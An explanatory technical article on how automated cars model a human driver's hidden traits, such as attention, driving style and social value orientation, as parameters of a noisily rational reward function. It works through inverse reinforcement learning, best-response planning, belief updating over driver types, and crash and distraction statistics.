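# Modelling attentiveness and other hidden human traits as parameters of a reward function in human-robot interaction

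## Treating a person as someone who maximises a reward

Robots that share roads, kitchens and workshops with people have to predict what those people will do, and people differ in ways that no sensor measures. For example, an automated car may need to change lanes on a motorway while another car is alongside, slightly behind. If the other driver is watching the road, the automated car can edge over and the driver will probably slow down to open a gap, but if the driver is looking at a phone, the same movement could end in a collision. Cameras and radar can measure the other car's position and speed, but not whether its driver is paying attention.

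A person's internal state is anything about them that affects their actions and that the robot cannot observe directly, such as attention, goals or driving style. As *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) points out, a car can only infer such things, however good its sensors are. One way to infer them is to assume, as Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) did in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, that a driver chooses actions to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores the outcomes of those actions. The hidden trait is an unknown number, or set of numbers, in the formula. Drivers with different numbers act differently, so a driver's actions are evidence about the trait.

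### The parts of the model

The physical state, x, holds the position, heading and speed of both cars. The robot's action is u_R and the human's is u_H; in driving, each consists of steering and acceleration. Equations of motion give the next state from x and the two actions. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method at length. It treats the physical state as fully visible and the motion as deterministic, which is reasonable for encounters that last a few seconds.

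The human's reward at one moment is a weighted sum:

r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H)

Here φ is a list of features, measurable aspects of driving such as closeness to another car, and w is a list of weights saying how much each feature counts. The reward at each time step, r_H, is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Adding r_H over the next several time steps gives R_H, the reward for that stretch of driving.

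The reward parameter θ is the part of this formula that varies from person to person. In the driving work, θ is in effect the set of weights, so two drivers with different θ can score the same road differently. (The 2016 paper writes the hidden quantity as ϕ. The thesis switched to θ, which leaves φ free for the features.) The formula is useful if it predicts what drivers do, even if they don't do this arithmetic themselves.

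### Noisy choices, and rewards recovered from them

People do not always take the highest-scoring action, so the model needs some slack. The noisily rational model assumes that a person is exponentially more likely to take actions with higher reward:

P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) ∝ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions the person could have taken turns them into probabilities.

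Suppose the automated car edges over and the other driver can either brake or hold speed. If braking is worth 2 to an attentive driver and holding speed is worth 0, the probability of braking is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If braking is worth 0 to a distracted driver and holding speed is worth 1, the probability falls to about 0.27. An attentive driver is therefore a little over three times as likely to brake, and the robot can use that ratio to update its estimate of the driver's attentiveness when it sees brake lights.

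The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. Doubling the attentive driver's rewards raises the probability of braking to 0.98. Many papers represent this scale with a separate coefficient, β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how the model goes from completely random choice at β = 0 to perfect choice as β goes to infinity. The Berkeley formula has no β, so the overall scale of the weights has the same effect. The model therefore can't distinguish a driver who cares only mildly about everything from one who cares a great deal but chooses sloppily.

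Economists used the exponential rule long before roboticists did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on consumer choice, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In their derivation, each action carries its ordinary reward plus an extra amount that the chooser knows and the observer does not. If these extra amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the exponential formula gives exactly the probability that a given action has the largest total. On this account the chooser makes no mistakes, and the choices look random only because the observer is missing information. Roboticists more often attribute the apparent randomness to imperfect decisions by the person. The equation is the same under both interpretations, so how well it fits the data cannot show which is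 right. A driver who fails to brake may have made a mistake, or may have been responding to something the robot did not see.

The rule comes from a principle for choosing among a few distinct options, and it gives distorted probabilities when many of the options are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. With one path on each side, equally good, the model gives the left a probability of 0.5. If the right side is described as three almost identical paths, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, though nothing about the person has changed. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so driving involves many nearly identical options.

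A more important objection for distraction is that adding noise cannot produce a driver who *reliably* fails to brake. The noisily rational person always favours the best action, and *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a study of choice under risk, observes that the closest the model can come to someone who is systematically wrong is to make every action equally likely. To model a driver who reliably fails to brake, the modeller has to write a reward under which not braking scores higher. Sadigh and colleagues did this by giving the distracted driver a smaller weight on avoiding collisions.

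The weights usually come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds behaviour that earns it.) Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. The noisily rational model reduces this ambiguity because the algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded behaviour most probable. For a weighted sum, this means adjusting w until the model's simulated driver accumulates, on average, the same feature totals as the real one. The technique can work at large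 scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used it to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the modeller left out of the state. If a driver came close to another car because they had not seen it, and the model has no variable for whether they saw it, the fitted weights will make it look as though the driver did not mind being close.

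### Why the driver plays no game

The human's reward depends on what the robot does, and the robot's reward, r_R, depends on what the human does. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) therefore starts from a two-player game. Each player has its own reward function, with parameters θ_R for the robot and θ_H for the human, and may not know the other's. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own.

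Dragan gives up on that solution for several reasons. Computing it is intractable; Sadigh's thesis adds that it takes too much computation even with finitely many states and actions, and that no method was known for continuous ones. When the two rewards differ, the game also has many equilibria, and the robot could not determine which one the driver was following. Probably the most important reason is that people do not seem to solve games in everyday tasks, which faster computers would not change.

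The replacement comes from a companion paper by the same four researchers in the same year, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. It models the person as computing a best response, the action that maximises the human's reward when the robot's plan is taken as fixed:

BR(x, u_R; θ) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ)

A driver can only guess the robot's plan from what the robot has done so far. The model assumes this guess matches the robot's actual plan, on the grounds that a driver can extrapolate well enough over a short horizon. The robot then searches for the plan u_R that maximises its own reward, R_R(x, u_R, BR(x, u_R; θ)), where BR is the driver's predicted response. It carries out only the first step, observes the new state and plans again.

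A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles predicts a fixed path for each one and stays out of its way. It may never merge into dense traffic, because it cannot represent another driver slowing down to let it in. If the planner instead models the other driver's best response to its own actions, it can predict that the driver will slow down.

Simpler assumptions can work well when the person and the robot want the same thing. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot that treated them as perfect collaborators. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each human move than when it stuck to its original plan. But a shared reward is the wrong assumption for other drivers, because they have their own destinations.

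The best-response model is also limited because the driver reacts to the robot but never tries to influence it, so the model cannot represent someone who speeds up to bluff the automated car into yielding. Sadigh concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial settings but defends it for day-to-day ones. The method is also slightly inconsistent, because the robot treats the driver as an exact maximiser when it plans but as a noisy one when it interprets what the driver did. Planning against the full spread of likely responses would be more consistent, and Sadigh lists it among the next steps.

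### When θ is unknown

So far, the robot could use one θ, fitted beforehand and applied to everybody. But the merging car does not know the θ of the person it is dealing with. This uncertainty turns the planning problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions, with states, actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. It is partially observable when the decision-maker cannot see part of the state and has to act on a belief, which is a set of probabilities over what the unseen part might be.

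For the merging car, the full state is the pair (x, θ). The car observes x directly but not θ. It treats each of the driver's actions as an observation of θ, and the noisily rational model gives the probability of that action under each candidate θ. An exact solution to the POMDP would also determine when the car should act partly to learn about the driver, but nobody can compute one with continuous steering and speeds, so every working method approximates.

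Sadigh and colleagues assume that θ stays constant during the encounter. This is plausible for driving style but less so for attention, and the thesis itself notes that a driver's style may change when a phone distracts them. They also limit the number of candidate values for θ. Keeping a belief over every possible set of weights is intractable, so the robot considers only a handful of candidates, called types, such as one for "attentive" and one for "distracted".

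The word "type" has a longer history in game theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) set out to avoid an infinite regress. If two firms do not know each other's costs, each firm's pricing depends on what it believes about the other's costs, on what it believes the other believes about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi instead assumed that chance draws each player from a population of types before play begins. Every player knows their own type and the odds governing the draw, but not anyone else's type. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about one hidden draw, which ordinary probability can handle.

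The types in the driving model are narrower than Harsanyi's because a reward parameter covers only a player's payoffs, while Harsanyi's types also cover the player's beliefs and information. A driver who has not seen the merging car appears to differ from an attentive one in information, and Harsanyi's types can represent that difference directly. The driving model has to represent it as a difference in what the driver values.

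### Serving a person and predicting one

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later combined the two 2016 papers into a single account in *Planning for Cars that Coordinate with People*, which treats human actions as observations of parameters "like driving style or attention level". Dragan's broader formulation uses the same mathematics for a robot that helps someone and for one that only has to get past them. The two uses are easy to confuse because the inference step is identical in both.

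In the first use, the robot infers a person's reward in order to pursue it. Dragan argues that designers are bad at writing down what they want, so a robot built to help people should stay uncertain about its objective. It should treat corrections, orders and even the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the real objective. Dragan and collaborators proved, in a model of shutdown orders, that a robot has a positive incentive to accept the orders if it treats them as information about its objective.

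In the second use, the robot infers a stranger's reward to predict what the stranger will do. Dragan's example of an automated car contains both uses, because the car has the same objective as its passenger and a different one from other drivers. Learning about another driver's θ changes the car's prediction of what that driver will do, but not the car's own reward function.

If a car has the wrong θ for its passenger, it may competently pursue the wrong goal, whereas the wrong θ for the driver alongside leaves its goal correct but may lead it to expect a gap that never opens. The ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning also matters less for prediction. If two reward functions give the same forecast in every situation the car will meet, they predict equally well, even if only one describes what the driver cares about.

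In traffic, a car infers attentiveness to predict what other drivers will do. Modelling a distracted driver as someone who puts a small weight on avoiding collisions can help predict that the driver may not brake, even if it misdescribes what the driver wants. If the car inferred the same small weight for its own passenger and tried to maximise that passenger's reward, it would drive as if collisions hardly mattered.

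## Why attention and driving style matter for safe automated driving

A trait should have its own parameter if drivers differ in it often and widely enough to change what the automated car should do. Attention clearly qualifies, although it is hard to say how many drivers are distracted at any moment.

### How often drivers are distracted

In the United States, crashes involving a distracted driver killed 3,208 people and injured about 315,000 in 2024, according to *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. These crashes accounted for 8 per cent of all road deaths and 13 per cent of injuries. Nearly half of the people killed were outside the distracted driver's vehicle.

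The death count comes from a census of fatal crashes and the injury count from a sample of police reports, so both depend on what an officer wrote down afterwards. Some states' report forms have a field for distraction, while others leave it to the officer's narrative. Officers can't interview drivers who died, and survivors have little reason to admit that they were texting. About half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. A few errors inflate the count instead. For example, it can include a driver who was looking at a street sign, which is part of driving.

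The police figures are probably much too low. NHTSA also cites an estimate by Blincoe and colleagues, who used observations of ordinary driving to attribute 29 per cent of all crashes in 2019, and 10,546 deaths, to distraction. The police-based count did not exceed 3,521 deaths in any year from 2020 to 2024.

Observations of this kind come from naturalistic studies, in which cameras record people's everyday driving. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of one such study, the 100-Car study, that found inattentive drivers in about 80 per cent of crashes and 65 per cent of near-crashes. Some of the difference from 29 per cent arises because inattention includes fatigue as well as distraction.

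We can infer little about risk from these shares without also knowing how often drivers are inattentive when nothing goes wrong. Another naturalistic study that Schmitt and colleagues cite found drivers busy with familiar secondary tasks, such as choosing a radio station, for up to 25 per cent of their driving time. The definitions differ too much to divide one figure by the other, but most of that time evidently passes without incident. Schmitt and colleagues attribute this to compensation, meaning that drivers learn to fit such tasks around the demands of driving.

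Long glances are harder to compensate for. In experiments that Schmitt and colleagues cite, drivers who looked away for too long reacted more slowly when the car ahead braked, and kept their lane less well. According to NHTSA, a text takes a driver's eyes off the road for five seconds. At 55 mph (about 25 metres per second), the car travels roughly 120 metres in that time, compared with 25 metres during a one-second look at the speedometer. The risk should grow faster than the distance, because a driver who follows two seconds behind another car still has some margin after a one-second glance but may have none after five.

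To predict how a stranger will drive, an automated car needs an initial estimate of how likely they are to be distracted, and the most useful figure for that is the share of drivers who are distracted at a given moment. For NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026), roadside observers saw 4.5 per cent of drivers handling a device in daylight, up from 3.0 per cent in 2023, and 8.7 per cent of those who looked 16 to 24 years old. The observers only watched cars that had stopped at signs and lights, where picking up a phone may feel safer. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *Distracted Driving Fell 8.6% in 2024*, from a company that measures driving through phones, reported 1 minute 22 seconds of phone handling per hour of driving, or about 2.3 per cent of the time, a fall of 11.3 per cent in the same year. The trends may differ because drivers are saving their phones for red lights, or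 because one of the measurements is wrong. Either way, a few per cent is a sensible starting estimate for phone use alone, and daydreaming would add to it.

### Who hits an automated car

Waymo has the most driverless traffic of any company with published mileage. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in *Fortune* in November. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

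The crashes that remain mostly involve somebody else hitting the automated car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines company reports of 736 crashes involving Waymo and its competitors on American public roads between July 2021 and December 2024. The automated car was not the striking vehicle in 665 of them (90 per cent), and it was standing still in 429. Most of the crashes were minor, because the rules at the time required companies to report almost any contact. The researchers judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes were, or may have been, serious enough for an ordinary person to report. These included 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo and two in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle.

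Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 times for human drivers in the same areas. This 40 per cent difference is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, but the rates do not support the idea that automated cars brake oddly and surprise the drivers behind them. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at a rate 91 per cent lower than human drivers did. Being hit from behind therefore makes up a large share of Waymo's crashes mainly because crashes caused by its own driving are rare.

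More recent data fit this pattern. Waymo lists 88 front-to-rear injury crashes through June 2026, compared with about 169 expected for human drivers. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes now make up roughly half of all its injury crashes. The 88 include any in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead, but those are a small minority if the earlier ratio of 13 to two still holds.

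None of these totals measures how well the cars deal with inattentive drivers. The crash counts do not include whether the other driver was looking at the road. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human benchmark also includes distracted, drunk and aggressive drivers, so a robotaxi would compare well just because it is never distracted or drunk, even if it predicted other people badly. Of the 64 more serious crashes, 28 happened while the Waymo was stationary. A car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver coming up behind, however accurately it estimates that driver's attention.

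The published comparison also covers only surface streets, so it leaves out freeway merging. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, but the state barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason for caution, which is that the software keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles come from versions no longer in use.

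### Two ways to misjudge a driver

An automated car that mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one may merge in front of someone who doesn't brake. If it makes the opposite mistake, it waits when the driver would have made room. This holds up the traffic behind it and, in dense traffic, may keep it from merging at all.

A collision costs far more than a wait, and a little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the other driver is distracted, C the cost of a collision and D the cost of waiting for another gap. In the harshest case attentive drivers always brake, distracted drivers never do, and every merge in front of a distracted driver ends in a crash. Merging then has an expected cost of pC and waiting costs D, so the car should merge only if

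p < D / C

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a wait, the car should merge only when the probability that the other driver won't let it in is below 0.001. The roadside figure of 4.5 per cent is 45 times that limit. A car that relied only on this average would never merge, although more than 95 in 100 drivers would have let it in.

Real merges are less likely to end in a crash, because distracted drivers look up and the automated car can back out. Suppose that only one in 20 merges in front of a distracted driver ends in a crash. The threshold rises to 0.02, which is still below 0.045, so the car waits for every driver unless it has evidence about the individual. In the earlier example, attentive drivers were a little over three times as likely as distracted ones to brake when the car edged over. Seeing brake lights once would lower p from 0.045 to about 0.014, which is low enough for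 the car to merge. In the harsh case, it would need four independent sightings.

Safety statistics count crashes but not needless hesitation. A car that hesitates at every junction can therefore have an excellent crash record while delaying its passengers and the people queuing behind it. Worst-case safety distances involve the same trade-off, since they protect against a driver failing to brake but make the car give up more gaps in traffic.

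The planners described earlier hesitate in this way because they treat other cars as moving obstacles. Suppose cars in the next lane travel at 25 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, which leaves about 33 metres of open road in front of each. The merging car is 4.5 metres long and must have 25 metres clear at each end, so it needs a gap of 54.5 metres. If the planner forecasts that every car will hold its speed, it predicts that every gap will stay at 33 metres and finds none big enough, however far ahead it forecasts. But if the driver behind a gap slows by just 2 metres per second, the gap is big enough in about 11 seconds.

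Representing the forecast's uncertainty more accurately does not help, because the range of places each car might be widens the further ahead the planner looks, until the ranges cover the gaps between cars. Treating another car as a moving obstacle amounts to assuming that its driver is always distracted, since the planner assumes that nothing the automated car does will change the other car's path. Expecting every driver to respond like an attentive one is the opposite error.

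Driving style also matters, because an assertive driver may see the merging car and close the gap anyway. The merge fails, as it would with a distracted driver, but the assertive driver will usually brake to avoid a collision. An automated car that can't tell the two apart has to treat an assertive driver as if they hadn't seen the merging car.

### What changes quickly and what the car can see

Traits differ in how long an estimate stays accurate and in what evidence the automated car can get. The evidence depends mostly on whether the person is in that car or another one.

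| Trait | Changes over | Evidence about a driver in another car | Evidence about a person in one's own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving style | Years | Speed, following distance, response to merging cars | Chosen settings, earlier trips |
| Intention | Seconds | Indicators, slowing, drifting within the lane | Destination, direct questions |
| Attention | Less than a second | Late or missing reactions | Gaze and head position from a cabin camera |

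Driving style hardly changes, whereas an intention ends once the driver has changed lane or turned off. Everything a driver has done during an encounter therefore remains relevant to judging their style, but a stranger's car may be in view for only a few seconds.

Attention is awkward to model as a constant trait because a driver's eyes can return to the road in a fraction of a second, so a belief formed two seconds ago may already be wrong. Schmitt and colleagues similarly note that crash risk can change over seconds. But "distracted" can refer either to where the driver is looking now or to an ongoing activity, such as writing a message, that continues while the driver repeatedly looks up and down. A reward parameter that stays constant for one encounter suits the activity better than the gaze. Gaze direction affects how late the driver reacts, which reaction-time models describe more directly.

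Steady driving is also weaker evidence of attention than it seems. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of a decade of research, Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that experienced drivers can steer using peripheral vision alone, but that drivers who must rely on it respond slowly when the car ahead brakes. A driver who stays in lane may therefore still fail to notice a car merging in front.

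An automated car can watch the eyes of the person inside it and ask them questions. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) discusses cars that drive themselves but may need the person to take over. In one example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and says "I'm ready". The glance may mean that the driver has understood the scene, or only that they did as asked. Feng also separates lasting preferences from present capacity. Knowing that somebody likes brisk driving does not help the car judge whether they can take the wheel now. A passenger in a driverless taxi never has to take over, so only their preferences matter for the driving itself.

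Even a clear view of someone's eyes does not show whether they have noticed something. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe "looked but failed to see" errors, in which a driver at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it anyway. This difficulty is partly avoided when an automated car models the driver alongside, because it observes that driver only through the motion of their vehicle. A driver who looked at the merging car without registering it and a driver who was reading a message both fail to brake, so a model can assign them the same type when predicting the next few seconds.

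## Writing a trait into the human's reward function

To predict behaviour from a trait, a modeller has to decide which parameters of the human reward function differ between people with and without the trait. For attention, Sadigh and colleagues fitted one reward function to recorded driving, then changed part of it by hand to describe a distracted driver.

### Five features and one recorded driver

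Sadigh describes driving with five features:

- Road boundary: c₁ · exp(−c₂ · d²), where d is the distance to the edge of the road and the constants c₁ and c₂ set the height and width of the curve. The value is highest at the edge and fades quickly, so a negative weight keeps the driver on the road.
- Lane centre: a curve of the same shape around the middle of the lane, with a positive weight.
- Speed: (v − v_max)², the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit. A negative weight favours driving at the limit.
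- Heading: how closely the car points along the road.
- Collision avoidance: a Gaussian, or bell-shaped hill, over the distance between the two cars, with a negative weight.

The collision hill is longer along the automated car's heading than across it. With a spread of 6 metres lengthwise and 1.5 metres sideways, for example, a car centred 3.5 metres to the side, in the next lane, scores 0.07, while a car centred 6 metres behind, almost touching the bumper, scores 0.61. If the hill were round, the score would depend only on distance, and normal driving side by side would count as more dangerous than tailgating.

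Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among several automated cars, and fitted the weights to their actions by inverse reinforcement learning. Because steering and acceleration vary continuously, the calculation requires an integral over every possible sequence of actions. The researchers approximated this integral near the recorded path, using a method by Levine and Koltun. The recorded driving therefore only has to be better than slight variations on it, not the best of all possible drives.

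The other cars in the simulator followed routes computed in advance, so none of them made room for the driver. The fitted weights may therefore describe someone who drives a little more carefully than they would among cars that react.

Simulator code from a later project in Sadigh's lab, *world.py*, gives an idea of how large the weights are. Its defaults are 1 for the lane centre, −50 for the road edge, 10 for being on the road, 10 for speed and −60 for closeness to other cars. An unused line below them lists similar weights with three decimal places, such as −57.604 for other cars, which look like fitted values that somebody later rounded to get the defaults. Each weight multiplies a feature with its own scale, so a weight of −60 does not by itself mean that collisions matter 60 times as much as lane position.

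### Lowering the collision weight

Sadigh and colleagues modelled a distracted driver by reducing the weight on collision avoidance and keeping the other fitted weights. Their paper does not report the size of the reduction. This driver still follows the lane and the speed limit but is penalized less for being close to another car.

Collision avoidance is the only one of the five features that depends on the automated car's position, so the automated car can influence the driver only through the weight on that feature. With a weight of zero, the driver would not respond to the automated car at all, and with a small weight the driver responds weakly. The model could predict braking correctly without accurately describing inattention.

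The researchers learned one list of weights from one person's data. They decided for themselves how many types of driver to model, which weight differs between the attentive and the distracted driver, and by how much. They also assumed that distraction changes nothing else, although drivers who look away for too long keep their lane less well.

The researchers did not use data from distracted drivers to create the distracted type. The 2016 paper mentions that the types could be learned by recording people whose internal state has been measured directly and fitting a reward function for each state. Sadigh's thesis also mentions learning clusters of θ from data, but it uses the hand-adjusted weights in its experiments and leaves automatic clustering to future work. Sadigh and colleagues concede that a reward function for each type might be difficult to acquire and might not be accurate.

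### A worked example with two actions

A simplified version shows what lowering the weight does. A driver in the next lane can brake (B) or keep speed (K), and the automated car can edge in or hold back. The driver's reward is

R_H = progress − w_c × risk

Braking gives a progress of 0 and a risk of 0. Keeping speed gives a progress of 1 and a risk of 1 if the automated car edges in, or 0.1 if it holds back. The reward parameter θ is the collision weight w_c, which is 4 for an attentive driver and 1 for a distracted one.

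Braking always has a reward of 0, and e⁰ is 1, so the noisily rational model gives

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − w_c × risk))

| Driver | Automated car | Reward for keeping speed | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Edges in | 1 − 4 × 1 = −3 | 0.95 |
| Distracted | Edges in | 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 | 0.50 |
| Attentive | Holds back | 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Distracted | Holds back | 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.29 |

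The two types differ by 0.45 when the automated car edges in and by less than 0.07 when it holds back. The collision weight multiplies risk, so it has little effect in uneventful traffic, where the two drivers look almost the same.

Real drivers rarely brake for a car that stays in its own lane, but the modelled attentive driver does so about a third of the time because small rewards make its choices noisy. Doubling every reward would lower that probability to 0.23. The distracted driver's probability would stay at 0.50, because the progress and risk terms in its reward cancel exactly.

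### Two types or a continuous scale

With two types, the belief is a single number, the probability that the driver is attentive, and the planner has to predict only two responses to each possible plan. Researchers still use two-type models. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) has a cautious type, which slows to below the automated car's speed and opens a gap, and an aggressive type, which speeds up to close it. The type sets the driver's target speed directly, without a reward function. This is simpler, but someone has to decide in advance how each type reacts, whereas a reward function can also give predictions for situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

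*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) instead lets the driver's trait take any value on a scale. The belief about the trait is a bell curve with a best estimate and a variance, both updated by a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities from noisy measurements. The trait also enters the equations for how the driver's car responds, rather than a reward function.

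A scale suits phone use less well than driving style, because driving style varies by degree, while a driver is usually either reading a message or not. In the worked example, suppose the automated car assigns equal probability to the attentive and distracted types. If it edges in, the driver will brake with a probability of 0.73, the average of 0.95 and 0.50. A planner that assumed a driver halfway between the two, with w_c = 2.5, would predict 0.82, and so would put the chance that the driver keeps speed at 0.18 instead of 0.27. Taking the variance into account would reduce this error, but a single bell curve would still give most of its probability to values between the two types, which few drivers have.

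### Setting the types by hand or finding them in data

Setting types by hand lets a modeller represent dangerous drivers without recording any, but the predictions then depend on the weights the modeller chose. With a collision weight of 1, the distracted driver brakes for a car that edges in with probability 0.50. That probability would be 0.27 with a weight of 0 and 0.73 with a weight of 2.

Modellers can check a hand-made type by asking people whether it looks right. Researchers at Toyota Research Institute did this for *HMIway-env*, a driving simulator that includes models of distracted and cautious driving, by collecting feedback from online raters. This can catch a type that nobody would recognise, but it cannot show that the type brakes as often as real distracted drivers do, because the raters may share the modeller's misconceptions.

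Driver types can also come from clustering recorded driving. *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises each driver by the average, maximum and standard deviation of their speed and acceleration. It then uses the k-means algorithm to sort drivers with similar values into three groups, which it labels aggressive, normal and conservative. The recordings contained 307 usable lane changes and came from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle paths filmed on Californian freeways.

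The groups come from data, but the modeller still chooses the six statistics, the number of groups and their names. None of these statistics measures how a driver reacts to another car, which an automated car needs to know before merging. The statistics also depend on the traffic, so a calm driver on a clear road could look more aggressive than an impatient one in a queue. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, a version of their system without explicit driving styles still performed strongly, so the styles added little on that test beyond what the system learned from the cars' motion.

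Clustering the reward parameters, as Sadigh proposed, would avoid some of this. A modeller would fit a separate θ to each driver and then group the drivers by θ. In principle, two people with the same reward function would end up in the same group even if one drove in heavy traffic and the other on an empty road. But each driver would have to supply enough data, including some close encounters with other cars. If no other car comes near, the collision feature stays close to zero and the recording contains almost no information about its weight.

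Many planners fix their driver types before the car sets off. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) sets the parameters of its driver model by clustering demonstrations or using expert judgement, and keeps them constant on the road. Such a planner can update its estimate of which type a driver belongs to, but it cannot correct the types themselves if, for example, its aggressive type is too mild.

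### Goals as features

The same construction can represent a driver's goal. Sadigh gives each possible goal its own feature, and each candidate θ puts weight on only one of them. To infer whether a driver wants to merge, for example, the automated car compares a θ that rewards the driver for reaching the automated car's lane with one that rewards staying in the current lane. In *world.py*, a goal feature is the negative squared sideways distance from a target position, with a weight of 10, so the reward rises as the car approaches the target.

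This assumes that the driver pursues one goal at a time and that the list includes that goal. The list also grows quickly when goals are combined with other traits. Three goals and two levels of attention give six types, and the planner has to predict a response for each.

Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, go further and give each mode of behaviour its own reward function. Their example from driving is tailgating versus keeping a safe distance. In their main application, a person and a mobile robot have to pass each other on the left or the right. The model first assigns a probability to each side and then predicts the person's path given that side. The probability of each side depends on past movements and on signals that the robot sends to a device the person wears. This makes sense for an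 intention, because the robot can change the person's intention by announcing its own, whereas θ in the 2016 model is constant.

### How much a driver values other people's outcomes

Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, describes how a person trades their own benefit against other people's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used it as the hidden trait of a driver. It takes the form of an angle, α:

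R_H = cos α × (own reward) + sin α × (others' reward)

At 0° the driver cares only about their own outcome, at 90° only about other people's, and at 45° about both equally. A negative angle describes someone who wants others to do badly.

Suppose there is no collision risk, and keeping speed is worth 1 to the driver and 0 to the automated car, while braking is worth 0 to the driver and 1 to the car. A driver at 0° then brakes with probability 0.27, one at 45° with probability 0.50, and one at 90° with probability 0.73. The angle changes the balance between the two rewards but not their overall scale.

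Schwarting and colleagues report that including social value orientation reduced prediction error by 25 per cent. The test covered 92 merges by human drivers, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International. This is good evidence that drivers differ in something like courtesy, or at least that an extra parameter of this kind improves a model's predictions.

Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, estimate the angle from three seconds of motion and pass it to a neural network that predicts the next five. On NGSIM, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths was 0.28 metres, versus 0.35 for the best competing method. On HighD, a collection of German motorway traffic filmed by drones, it was 0.24 metres versus 0.31. Their system also uses the automated car's planned path and a different kind of network from its competitors, so the angle accounts for only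 part of the improvement.

One example from Zhou and colleagues raises doubts about what the angle measures. A car travelling at about 16 metres per second is preparing to move into a lane where another car is doing about 7. Both cars start with an estimated angle near 0°. The slower car stays slow, and its estimate climbs to about 135°, which they interpret as strong altruism. After the merge, the slower car speeds up and its estimate falls to about 22°.

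A driver's regard for others is very unlikely to have changed that much in about six seconds, and the same paper assumes that social value orientation stays consistent during short interactions. An angle of 135° also gives the driver's own reward a negative weight, as if the driver wanted to be worse off. More likely, the slower car was in slow traffic, and the model's estimate reflected its low speed as generosity. The estimate may still improve predictions, but as a summary of the car's current motion rather than a trait of its driver.

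### Learned latent vectors

A modeller can also learn the parameters with a neural network. The network is trained to compress a driver's recent motion into a latent vector, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, that helps predict what the driver does next. These numbers can capture differences that nobody thought to define as features.

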